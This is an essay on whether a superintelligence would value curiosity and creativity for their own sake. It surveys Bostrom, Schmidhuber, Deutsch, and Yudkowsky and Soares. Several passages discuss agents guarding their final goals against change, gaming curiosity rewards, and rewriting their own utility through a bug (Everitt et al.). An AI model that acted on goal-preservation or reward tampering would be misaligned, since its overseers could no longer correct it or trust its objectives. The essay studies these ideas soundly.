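# Would a superintelligence want knowledge and creativity for their own sake?

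## What it means to want knowledge for its own sake

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who think about such machines expect them to take up science and art out of a desire to understand the universe and make new things, much as gifted humans do. These people assume, though they seldom say so, that curiosity and the wish to create come with intelligence. This assumption may be wrong, because evolution may have given humans these traits for reasons that do not apply to machines, and perhaps only some humans have them strongly.

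In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two critics of the race to build superintelligence, go through the arguments they have heard for hurrying. One is that a superintelligent machine would inevitably value novelty, variety and the creative spirit, because nothing that refused to explore could be truly intelligent. On this view, the machine would therefore build a good future. This argument depends on curiosity following from intelligence.

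The answer also affects whether a superintelligence would arrive in the way many people predict. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this feedback an "intelligence explosion". The very rapid, hard-to-foresee change that people expect from it is called the singularity.

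Good's argument establishes that each machine *could* design its successor, but not that it would. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a version of the argument that holds only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. One class of defeater is insufficient motivation. A machine that could build its successor but had no reason to would stop the explosion, unless its owners gave it a reason. Curiosity would be one reason, and many other goals might be too.

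### Agents and their goals

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes over others. It is not always obvious whether something is an agent. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses the informal test that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals. The test doesn't depend on feelings. People usually feel something when they want something, but the chess program Stockfish, an example from *If Anyone Builds It*, beats the best humans without feeling excited about winning. "Wanting" here means steering toward an outcome, with or without a feeling.

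A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, a goal many people pursue every year though hardly anyone has a drive to do it. Knowledge is harder to classify because it can be both kinds of goal at once. A doctor may study anatomy both to treat patients and because it is fascinating. One way to tell the two motives apart is to remove the practical purpose. If the doctor keeps studying anatomy after retiring, knowledge of it was partly a final goal.

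Definitions of superintelligence concern performance. Chalmers defines it as a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Armstrong sets a lower bar, defining a "superhuman AI" as one that exceeds the best human at all or almost all tasks. Both assume that one can rank minds by intelligence, and Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that writers on the singularity assume without examination that intelligence is a single dimension. The objection is fair, but it matters less here than elsewhere, because one can ask whether excellence across the whole range of intellectual work brings a love of that work even if no single number measures the excellence.

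Bostrom argues that a superintelligence need not want knowledge for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis, which he named, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His extreme example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He also lists values commonly associated with wisdom in humans that we should not assume a superintelligence will share, and scientific curiosity is first on the list.

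The thesis is false if taken literally, as Armstrong points out while defending a narrower version. Some goals are too complex for any agent to work with. Others refer to the agent's own intelligence, and an agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long. A general aversion to learning is probably one of the few final goals that high intelligence tends to exclude, since an agent that acted on it would soon fall behind. But Armstrong's exceptions do not rule out an agent that is merely indifferent to learning for its own sake.

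The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Good thought that humans would probably construct the machine in their own image, in which case some human curiosity might carry over, but Good declined to guess what principles later machines would follow once machines were designing them. The thesis also uses Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which leaves out motives. Someone who thinks curiosity is part of intelligence will want to dispute that definition before considering the thesis.

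### Three things called curiosity

In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares complains that people use the word "curiosity" for three different things without distinguishing them. The first is a set of behaviours that help an agent understand the world, such as noticing a surprise, attending to it and investigating it until they find an explanation. The second is a drive that makes finding things out rewarding in itself, which evolution used to produce those behaviours in humans and other animals. The third is curiosity as something people value for its own sake, counting the pursuit of knowledge among the things that make life worth living.

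Seeking knowledge, having a drive to seek it, and believing it is valuable don't always occur together. An insurance investigator without the drive may find the files tedious but read every page for the salary. A raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container in the trash quite possibly has the drive, but surely has no beliefs about the value of knowledge. A rich person who never looks at the sky may leave a fortune to an observatory because they believe humanity ought to understand the stars, despite having hardly any drive to learn about them.

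Soares argues that a machine must behave in many of the ways curious people do to achieve anything difficult, but warns that it doesn't follow that the machine will care about curiosity as people do. Soares compares this to survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck has flattened it, and a robot that works this out will stay off the road without any fear of death. This warning seems right. Soares also suspects that the machine won't in fact care about curiosity as people do, but one can accept the warning and still doubt this, because a machine might come to love knowledge by some other route.

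The difference between the drive and the conviction is easier to miss. Hunger serves to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal wants the food in front of it and need not have any goal about nutrients. Curiosity may work the same way. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares seven psychological theories of why people are most curious about things they already half know. It concludes that fairly simple mechanisms, such as a response to uncertainty or to partial familiarity, could bring a learner close to gaining as much knowledge as possible in the time it has, even if nothing in the learner represents knowledge gains. Such a learner has knowledge as a goal by Armstrong's outside test, although internally it has only a few habits that happen to accumulate knowledge.

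The difference between having a curiosity drive that merely serves other goals and wanting knowledge as a final goal may hardly matter for an animal, but it could matter a great deal for a machine that can rewrite itself. Bostrom argues that an agent generally has reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. It does not have the same reason to protect a drive that merely serves those goals, and might delete the drive if it found a more efficient way to serve them. So a machine with a curiosity drive and a machine that wants knowledge as a final goal can behave the same way today but differently after they first modify themselves.

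Scientists who study curiosity have not agreed on a definition either. In *To know or not to know?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) call it difficult to define formally and offer two broad descriptions: a drive to explore novel objects, and a motivation to acquire information without an outside incentive. *Boredom and curiosity*, another 2024 review, distinguishes curiosity from boredom. A bored individual seeks almost anything more informative than their monotonous situation, whereas a curious one seeks the particular fact that would fill a gap in their knowledge.

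"Wanting knowledge" can mean wanting to have answers or wanting to work them out. Someone who wants to solve a puzzle is annoyed to be told the answer. The phrase also leaves open which knowledge is wanted. Bostrom's pi calculator produces mathematical facts endlessly and for no further purpose, but most people would hesitate to call it a lover of knowledge. They mean something broader by the term, a wish to understand many kinds of things, with some sense of which truths are worth having.

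### Creativity as an ability and as a wish

"Creative" is similarly ambiguous, since it can describe what an agent is able to make or what it wants to make. A superintelligence is creative in ability more or less by definition. Armstrong's superhuman AI, for example, does the best research and writes the most successful novels, and most people would rank its art among the very best. We can't tell from this description whether it would ever write a novel that nobody had asked for. The dispute is about whether a superintelligence would want to create, which is a separate question from whether it could.

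In humans, the wish to create may be closely tied to curiosity. *A shared novelty seeking basis for creativity and curiosity* proposes that creativity and curiosity both come from a single mechanism of novelty seeking, partly because the same brain regions are involved in both. If that is right, more curious people will also tend to be more creative. But the proposal is about human brains, and a machine might reach original results by a quite different process, such as a very large search that keeps whatever scores well.

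### What information is worth to an agent with no curiosity

An agent that doesn't want knowledge for its own sake will still seek it when it helps with other goals. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do at its goals if it learns something before acting. This value can be used to calculate how much effort the agent will put into seeking information.

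Suppose an agent must choose between two options. The first is known to be worth 5. The second is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Without more information, the agent should take the first option. Now suppose it can find out what the second option is worth before choosing. It will take the second option if that turns out to be worth 10 and the first otherwise, which gives an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The information is therefore worth 7 − 5 = 2, and the agent should give up anything less than 2 to get it, even though it has no curiosity.

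The figure depends on how much the information could change the choice. Here is the same problem with different payments for the known option:

| Known option pays | Best without information | Expected with information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The agent will give up the most to learn about the other option when the two options look equally good to it. When the known option is worth 12, it will give up nothing, because nothing it could learn about the other option would change its choice. An observer who saw only the first two rows could easily mistake this agent for a curious one.

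Two years after his article on the ultraintelligent machine, Good proved that free information never lowers the expected result for an agent with coherent preferences. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. An agent that looks before acting can pick the best action for each possible finding, while an agent that doesn't look must pick one action to cover them all. The agent that looks can still pick that same action every time, so it cannot expect to do worse. It expects to do better unless the same action would be best whatever it found.

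The proof assumes that getting information uses no time or resources, but real inquiry uses both. Bostrom notes that the usual model also assumes that other agents cannot see what this one knows and that knowledge has no final value. The last assumption is the one at issue here. Without it, we can recognise curiosity when an agent gives up more for information than its practical use justifies. Suppose a second agent values finding out, for its own sake, at 1. In the original problem it will give up as much as 3 to find out, while the first agent will give up at most 2. When the known option yields 12, the second agent will still give up as much as 1 to find out, even though it can do nothing with the answer.

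Researchers who study animals use the same logic. In the experiments that Ajuwon and colleagues review, an animal chooses between an option that immediately signals whether food is coming and one that leaves it waiting without knowing. The signal can't help the animal get more food, and often the animal must give up some food to see it. An agent that valued information only as a means to other ends would never give up food for this signal.

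A superintelligence would investigate a great deal whatever its goals, so the open question is whether it would continue when investigation no longer served any other goal. There are four main views, some of which are compatible. The intrinsic view is that curiosity and creativity are part of being highly intelligent. One version ties them to compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves in describing its past data when it finds a new regularity. The instrumental view is that a superintelligence would gather knowledge only as a means to other goals. The training view is that the answer depends on how the agent developed, so curiosity could become a final goal in one machine but not in another equally able one. The minority view is that only a small, educated part of humanity loves knowledge for its own sake, and that these people have mistaken their own taste for a property of intelligence.

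## The view that curiosity is part of intelligence

The intrinsic view goes back at least to Aristotle, who opens the *Metaphysics* by saying that all humans by nature desire to know. His evidence is the pleasure people take in their senses, above all sight, even when they have no use for what they see. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that the gods have no debts to repay or dangers to face, so it would be absurd to picture them signing contracts or fighting bravely. He concludes that the only activity left for them is contemplation.

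Aristotle's argument by elimination works only for a being that lacks nothing. People who expect a superintelligence to devote itself to science often argue similarly that a mind that can get whatever it needs without effort will have nothing left to do but think. But Bostrom's pi calculator would always lack something, because there are always more digits to compute. Anyone defending the intrinsic view today has to explain why a mind that still has other goals to pursue would also care about knowledge.

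### A reward for saving bits

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on curious learning programs since 1990, gives the most detailed explanation. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he treats understanding as a kind of data compression. A record contains a regularity if a program shorter than the record can reproduce the record exactly. Newton's law of gravity fits into a short program that lets us store observations of falling apples in far fewer bits than a list of every position would take. Einstein's general relativity shortens the description further because it accounts for deviations that Newton's law doesn't explain.

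Schmidhuber's curious agent works in four steps:

1. It stores everything it has sensed and done.
2. It spends part of its computing time looking for regularities that let it encode this history in fewer bits.
3. Whenever it finds one, it receives an intrinsic reward in proportion to the number of bits it has saved.
4. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, and chooses those.

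Schmidhuber estimates that even a brain could store everything. If 10¹⁰ neurons have 10⁴ synapses each and a synapse holds 6 bits, the brain can hold 6 × 10¹⁴ bits. Half of that, spread over a lifetime of 3 × 10⁹ seconds, allows 10⁵ bits per second, roughly what a film of reasonable resolution needs. The last step makes the agent an explorer that picks its own data, as a scientist picks experiments and a baby picks toys, instead of analysing whatever data happens to arrive.

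Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits that observer needs to encode them. Something beautiful can still be dull, so he defines interestingness separately, as the rate at which the beauty increases:

I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t) / ∂t

Here B is the beauty of the data D to the observer at time t, and I is how interesting the observer finds them. Interest is highest while the description is shrinking fastest, and it disappears when the shrinking stops. For an agent that learns in separate steps, the simplest version of the reward is

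reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the number of bits that the compressor needs for the history. Both compressors have to work on the same history, because otherwise new observations would lengthen the record and hide the progress.

In an invented example, a machine can encode a record of planetary positions in 800,000 bits. It then discovers a law of motion that takes 2,000 bits to write down and leaves errors that take 298,000, so it can now reproduce the whole record from 300,000 bits. Its reward is the 500,000 bits saved. If it goes over the same record again with the same law, it gets no reward because it saves no more bits.

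| What the agent studies | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary record, law just discovered | 800,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Same record, law already known | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| A dark room | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Static on a television screen | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |

The agent finds the dark room and the static boring for opposite reasons. It can already predict the dark room perfectly, so it has nothing to learn there. Static is full of information in the mathematician Claude Shannon's technical sense, because nobody can predict the next frame. But that unpredictability also means the agent will never find a shorter description of it.

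Schmidhuber's first curious program, in 1990, received a reward whenever its predictions were wrong. Such an agent can sit forever in front of static, which it can never learn to predict. In 1991 he began to reward improvement in prediction instead. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) illustrates the newer rule with an agent among red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box contains noise. The agent soon learns to open the next red box, although it has never seen what is inside.

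### Science, art and jokes from one drive

In *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, Schmidhuber wrote that no theory of AI is convincing unless it explains curiosity and creativity. He derives both from the drive for compression progress. In his account, a physicist designs experiments to produce data that follow a law nobody knows yet. An artist combines familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts would separately, because the parts share a regularity the viewer had not noticed. A comedian does the same with familiar ideas. He thinks the main difference between science and art is that a scientist has to write the regularity down, while someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which of their memories became simpler.

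The drive also explains some everyday preferences. A listener choosing a song will avoid both one they have just heard ten times in a row and one so strange that they can find no order in it. Schmidhuber suggests that Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most listeners have trouble finding its structure, and that people who have studied its principles tend to like it more. He also cites his own experience of learning to juggle as an adult, when he noticed in the mirror that he grinned idiotically every time he improved. His small daughter later grinned the same way when she first stood up.

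These examples fit the theory well, but they are mostly anecdotes, and Schmidhuber proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy learning most when their predictions are improving fastest. The theory also explains boredom better than lasting affection. Someone who has known a song by heart for thirty years can't compress it any further, but may still want to hear it every week. Schmidhuber attributes some such cases to other rewards, like the memory of a first kiss, and leaves them outside the theory. That is reasonable, but it means an unknown share of people's love of art has nothing to do with compression.

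An agent that pursues this reward wants to learn for its own sake, because it gets the reward whether or not the discovery is useful for anything. Schmidhuber has therefore described how curiosity could be a final goal, but he has not shown that intelligence produces curiosity. In his equations, the agent's total reward is the sum of an external part, for things like reaching a target or avoiding a wall, and an intrinsic part for compression progress. If a designer left out the intrinsic part, the agent could still store data, compress them and plan.

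### Whether a very intelligent agent would need the drive

Schmidhuber has an argument that applies to every intelligent system. Past regularities usually continue into the future, so anything with goals should try to compress its history to plan better. This is a good argument for gathering knowledge, but it makes knowledge an instrumental goal.

Schmidhuber also concedes that an ideal learner would not need a curiosity reward, because it would find out for itself whether curiosity was useful in its world and would explore exactly as much as its other goals required. Theorists have defined "universal" learners of this kind, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing time.

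Schmidhuber would still build in a drive for curiosity, because real agents have limited computation. The proofs that universal learners are optimal leave out any fixed delay, however long, but such a delay can matter in practice for a machine that can carry out only so many operations per second. Outside rewards are also rare in many realistic situations. A robot rewarded only for building a working engine might try things for years without a success to learn from, while a curiosity reward would give it something to improve at every day. Schmidhuber reports that such rewards could speed up the collection of outside rewards in his experiments, and other engineers now use them in practical training. He admits assuming that understanding the past better can only help, which sets aside the possibility that curiosity harms the agent.

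This is a strong reason to expect curiosity drives in machines that have to learn with scarce feedback, but a weaker reason to expect them in a superintelligence. The drive is a shortcut for agents that cannot work out the value of exploring, and a superintelligence would be better at working it out than any earlier agent. Its abilities would still be finite, though, and it might take on problems as far beyond them as today's hardest problems are beyond ours, so the shortcut might always have some use.

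If curiosity became useless, an agent that could rewrite itself might delete it, for the reason Bostrom gives about drives that only serve other goals. Schmidhuber has designed such an agent, the "Gödel machine", which rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it can prove that the rewrite serves its goal. It would be sure to keep the curiosity its designers gave it only if its goal were compression progress itself.

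A more recent paper, *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), takes compression progress as the "single core objective of human and artificial agents", minus the resources used in observing, acting, computing and remembering. Csaky expects such an agent to want better senses and tools whenever these limit what it can learn, and to arrive at mathematics and physics as it tries to predict further ahead. The boldest hypothesis is that an agent might be forced in this direction even if its designers did not reward it for learning. This could happen to an agent that cannot stop interacting with the world, sees it only vaguely, and uses up resources with every action and change of plan. Good predictions would save it a lot of wasted effort, so it would have to become good at predicting.

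Csaky's paper is a working draft with a plan for experiments and no results yet. It states that the hypothesis would lose support if tighter constraints merely made the agent's behaviour collapse without improving its predictions. Even if the experiments succeed, they will have produced an agent that predicts because prediction saves resources. Such an agent has no reason to investigate a distant galaxy that will never affect its resources. A superintelligence with plentiful energy and excellent senses would also have less need to save resources by predicting than one with scarce energy and poor senses.

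### Curiosity that runs out

An agent that wants compression progress wants to save bits, which is not quite the same as wanting to understand the world. Yudkowsky gives a counterexample in which the agent satisfies the drive by solving puzzles it made itself. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become misleading once somebody tries to maximise it.

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) proves that one version of the reward is safe from this problem. In this version, the agent takes the same sealed test repeatedly, and its reward is the amount by which its error has fallen since the last test. If its error goes from 800 to 600, up to 650, and then down to 300, the rewards are 200, −50 and 350. They add up to 500, the difference between the first error and the last. The steps in between cancel out, so the agent cannot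 keep collecting reward without improving. The reward must be able to go negative, because an agent that gained from improving and lost nothing from getting worse could forget and relearn the same fact forever.

The guarantee is slightly weaker for a test of limited size, because the agent may gain a little from chance features of the questions. In the accompanying experiments, an attacker could also exploit a test reused without safeguards by learning only from the score. Drawing fresh questions or rounding the scores kept the attacker's gain within the proven limit.

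Schmidhuber's original agent measures its progress on its own history instead of a sealed test. The agent helps to write that history, so the proof doesn't protect against puzzles that the agent sets itself. With a sealed test, if the total reward equals the total fall in error, it can never exceed the initial error. An agent that starts with an error of 800 can earn at most 800, and once it has learned all it can from the test, it has no more reason to learn. This kind of curiosity lasts only if somebody keeps supplying new things that the agent can learn.

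### Endless novelty

In a 2024 position paper, *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman machine would have to produce new material to learn from. A system that learns from a fixed stock of human work will eventually use it up. To go beyond what humans know, it must keep producing things that are both novel and learnable, and keep learning from them. If this is right, every superintelligence will be the product of something that seeks novelty indefinitely, which is close to what the intrinsic view requires.

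The difficulty is choosing what to produce. A language model that simply trains on its own output gets worse, an effect called model collapse. Seeking only novelty also fails, because an agent that always visits what it has seen least often ends up visiting everything equally often and stops learning. Compression progress is a better guide, but the agent can measure it only after doing the work. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether an agent can predict which problems will lead to compression progress.

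Herrmann and Schmidhuber imagine a graph of the shortest known description of some data against the effort spent looking for it. The line falls in sudden drops, each of them a discovery. An agent partway along the line would like to know how likely another drop is. They prove that, under two simple assumptions about where data come from, this depends almost entirely on how long ago the last drop occurred. If s is the length of the stagnation since then, measured in bits of model complexity, the chance of another drop is roughly 2⁻ˢ, so after ten bits it is about one in a thousand. Each further bit stands for an enormous increase in running time. The size of the last discovery hardly matters, although many existing methods use it as their main guide.

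How much an agent has left to discover depends on the kind of world it lives in. Imagine one world where a monkey types the data at random, and another where it types a random computer program whose output is the data. The second world contains far more hidden order, so an agent there should expect much more progress, given the same record of past discoveries. To check the theory on real computations, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, from about 34 million programs in the smallest case to 2.3 billion in the largest. Recent progress again predicted further progress, which became less likely the longer the stagnation lasted.

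Herrmann and Schmidhuber call interestingness a necessary heuristic for an open-ended intelligence that works without human help. They may well be right, but an agent with no curiosity would want the same heuristic. A drug company that cares only about profit also has to decide which lines of research to continue, and the rule "stay with whatever gave a result most recently" would work as well for the company as for a curious researcher.

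The broader argument for open-endedness has a similar gap. It concerns the process that leads to a superintelligence, and a process can produce endless novelty even if nothing in it wants novelty. Biological evolution has done so for billions of years. An AI company might too, if engineers chose the new problems and a machine solved them for whatever reasons it had. The argument would support the intrinsic view if the machine had to choose the problems alone and could choose well only by enjoying them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do want the machine to choose alone, but their result is a rule that it could follow without enjoyment.

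They also doubt that a machine would be interested in the same things as people. A machine may learn nothing from something that teaches a human something new, because the two start with different knowledge and learn in different ways. They allow that all general intelligences might one day find the same things interesting, and Schmidhuber has forecast elsewhere that AIs will be fascinated by life. But compression progress depends on the observer, so a superintelligence could have the drive at full strength and still find most human science and art dull.

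### Deutsch on choosing one's own goals

The physicist David Deutsch ties creativity to intelligence more closely than Schmidhuber does. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can choose among existing guesses but cannot produce new ones. For Deutsch, then, creativity is part of ordinary thinking, not just of art and invention. Every child uses it to work out what other people mean, and a machine without it would not be generally intelligent.

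Deutsch then extends this from beliefs to goals. "Objectives are ideas like any others", he writes, and a thinker creates and improves them along the way. A chess program can only look for a win, but an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can think as people do, could give up a winning position for a more interesting one, invent a different game, or refuse to play. Deutsch believes that forcing a mind to serve one fixed purpose makes it worse at dealing with the unexpected. If he is right, the orthogonality thesis fails for superintelligence, the case that matters most, and the pi calculator could never become superintelligent because its fixed goal would make it too poor a thinker.

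The psychologist Steven Pinker challenged this step in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch had given the example of a machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity. If its builders had made it unable to think about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power, and in 1900 nobody could have known that uranium was relevant. Pinker accepted that such a machine should have no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it should have no limits on its goals. Deutsch answered that the machine would need values to decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or solar energy, and that it would eventually reach a dead end unless it could change those values.

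Pinker seems to have the stronger argument. The machine can change its mind about steam and solar energy and still want electricity. All the values in Deutsch's example concern means, and he would need an example in which a thinker could solve a problem only by changing its purpose for wanting the solution. Deutsch's view has some support, because people do not keep their ends and means neatly separate. Someone who takes up chemistry to earn a living may come to love it, and a machine that freely reorganised its ideas might change in the same way. But whether it did would depend on how its goals were stored and protected, which can differ between two equally intelligent machines.

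Deutsch's account of prehistory is also hard to use in support of the intrinsic view. He argues that early humans already had fully creative minds, because nobody can learn a language or a complicated craft without guessing what others are trying to do. Yet for hundreds of thousands of years almost nobody invented anything. Deutsch thinks their cultures suppressed new ideas so ruthlessly that adults lost even the wish for improvement, and used their creativity to copy tradition faithfully. This is a conjecture about people who left few traces, and the writer Matt Ridley puts more emphasis on the size of populations. If Deutsch is right, the wish to innovate must be natural enough that it took great cruelty to remove, but these cultures did remove it and left the creative ability in place.

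In September 2025 Deutsch discussed a test for AGI with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum physics, and could tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that" (quoted in Windows Central). He asked whether this would count as AGI. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

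Deutsch cares about the machine's story as much as its theory of quantum gravity. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations". Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish a functionalist view, on which creativity depends only on what a system produces, from an ontological one. The theory would be enough on the functionalist view, but Deutsch also wants to know that the machine chose the problem for its own reasons.

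Those reasons don't have to include curiosity. A machine that can choose its motivations can choose something other than physics, and Deutsch insists that it must be free to do so. It could also pass Altman's test by truthfully explaining that it worked on quantum gravity because it expected the theory to help it build faster processors.

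## The view that a superintelligence would use knowledge only as a means

A machine that studies quantum gravity only to get faster processors is what the instrumental view predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this view at length on If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Soares had made part of the case earlier, in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Their argument has five steps:

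1. Almost any goal requires an agent to investigate things it doesn't understand.
2. Enjoying discovery, as humans do, is one way to get an agent to investigate.
3. Estimating the value of information is another way, and it adapts faster.
4. An agent that already investigates well without the enjoyment has no reason to add it.
5. An agent that starts out with a curiosity drive may replace it with something more efficient.

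They conclude that a superintelligence will most likely investigate things because it has calculated that doing so serves its other goals. They are more confident that it won't care about the specifically human kind of curiosity.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge would be useful to a superintelligence. People who think it would also value knowledge for its own sake often start from the same point. They argue that an agent that didn't enjoy discovery would never investigate anything, and might die because it hadn't learned some important fact. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a false dilemma, because an agent can also investigate things for other reasons.

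### Doing the work without the drive

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to show that a machine can do without a motive that humans need. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, said that no machine would ever beat him or surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and the next year it beat him in a match. A young player who lost all passion for chess would probably never become a master, but Deep Blue won without any passion for the game, by searching a vast number of positions to find its moves.

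This comparison is better evidence about creativity than about curiosity. Deep Blue made a move that an expert thought was inspired, without any wish to be creative. But its programmers had given it the rules of chess, and it never had to find out anything about the world beyond the board. A superintelligence would have to decide which of countless unexplained facts were worth investigating, and in humans curiosity guides that choice.

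Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human curiosity isn't especially good at directing people toward useful knowledge. Evolution shaped it long before anyone did science, and has not had time to adjust it since. For a long time people were happy to explain lightning as Thor's anger. Students who learn how lightning works are often bored by the mathematics, although it is much more useful than the story. A machine that estimated how useful each subject was could turn to the mathematics as soon as it noticed that mathematics was useful.

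So human curiosity is probably far from the best possible guide, but the best guide need not be an explicit calculation, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist that it is. They expect that whatever first leads AIs to investigate puzzling things will resemble neither human curiosity nor a textbook formula.

### Discoveries that nobody could foresee

An obvious objection is that some discoveries prove useful in ways that no calculation could have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who notices an odd-looking patch of dirt, has no reason to think it matters, but digs anyway, just to know, and finds buried treasure. An article in Fair Observer discusses a real case. The physicist Richard Feynman saw a student throw a plate like a frisbee and began playing with the question of why it moved so oddly. By his own account, without that moment he would never have done the work that won him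 a Nobel Prize.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can think of cases where a pointless-looking inquiry proved useful only because they already have a sense of which such inquiries tend to be useful. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and the fact that their hand is still attached to their wrist doesn't make them curious at all. Evolution produced these differences by trial and error, and a machine could learn them from the historical record. It could form a general concept of information that turns out to be useful for non-obvious reasons, work out where such information tends to occur, and look there without any feeling about it.

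Suppose that digging up an odd patch takes 10 minutes, and that one patch in 500 hides something worth 10,000 minutes of work. The average patch is then worth 20 minutes, so the machine should dig even though it doesn't know what any particular patch contains. Later it learns that one patch in 100 hides something near old walls, but only one in 5,000 does in open fields. A patch near a wall is now worth 100 minutes and one in a field only 2, so the machine digs only near walls. A person who simply likes digging up odd patches might keep digging in both places.

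This is a good reply to the claim that only a curious mind could find the treasure. The machine can estimate how often discoveries of that kind happen without foreseeing any particular one. But it needs enough past cases to estimate from, and Feynman's plate is harder to categorize than a patch of dirt.

### Why a machine would refuse a new pleasure

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine without curiosity need not want to acquire it, even if the machine understands how enjoyable curiosity is. They imagine a machine whose only final goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It correctly predicts that a curious version of itself would be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that this version would make fewer cubes because it would spend some resources on happiness, so the machine chooses not to become curious.

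Suppose the machine has enough material for 100 cubes. If it adopts the new pleasure, it will make 90 cubes and spend the rest of the material on enjoyable investigations, which its new self will count as worth 30 cubes. The new self would score this future at 120 and the old future at 100, so it would be glad of the change. But the machine making the choice gives no credit for enjoyment, so it scores the new future at 90. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering a human a pill that creates an obsession with titanium cubes. Someone who had taken the pill would beg to keep the obsession, but that is hardly a reason to take it.

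They also doubt that a machine that did care about feeling good would tie that feeling to investigation. People open car doors to go places, and it would be odd to want a drug that made opening them delightful. A driver who took it might keep opening and closing the door instead of going anywhere. Similarly, a chess player can protect pawns when this helps to win, and would probably play worse after becoming fond of them.

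Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a more general version of the cube argument. They study agents that can rewrite their own goals at any time. A "hedonistic" agent judges each step of the future by the goal it will have by then. A "realistic" agent judges every step by the goal it has now, and takes into account that a new goal would change how it acts:

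hedonistic value = u₂(step 1) + γ u₃(step 2) + γ² u₄(step 3) + …

realistic value = u₁(step 1) + γ u₁(step 2) + γ² u₁(step 3) + …

Here u₁(step 2) rates the second step by the agent's first goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The hedonistic agent can reach that total by giving itself a goal that scores every situation as 1. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it make this change, and then no longer needs to play good chess. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because using it would make its future self win fewer games. If a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version of it will also act as well as possible by the original goal.

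The cube machine is a realistic agent in this sense. A hedonistic agent would be easier to talk out of making cubes, but it wouldn't become curious either, because awarding itself a high score would take less effort than earning one through curiosity.

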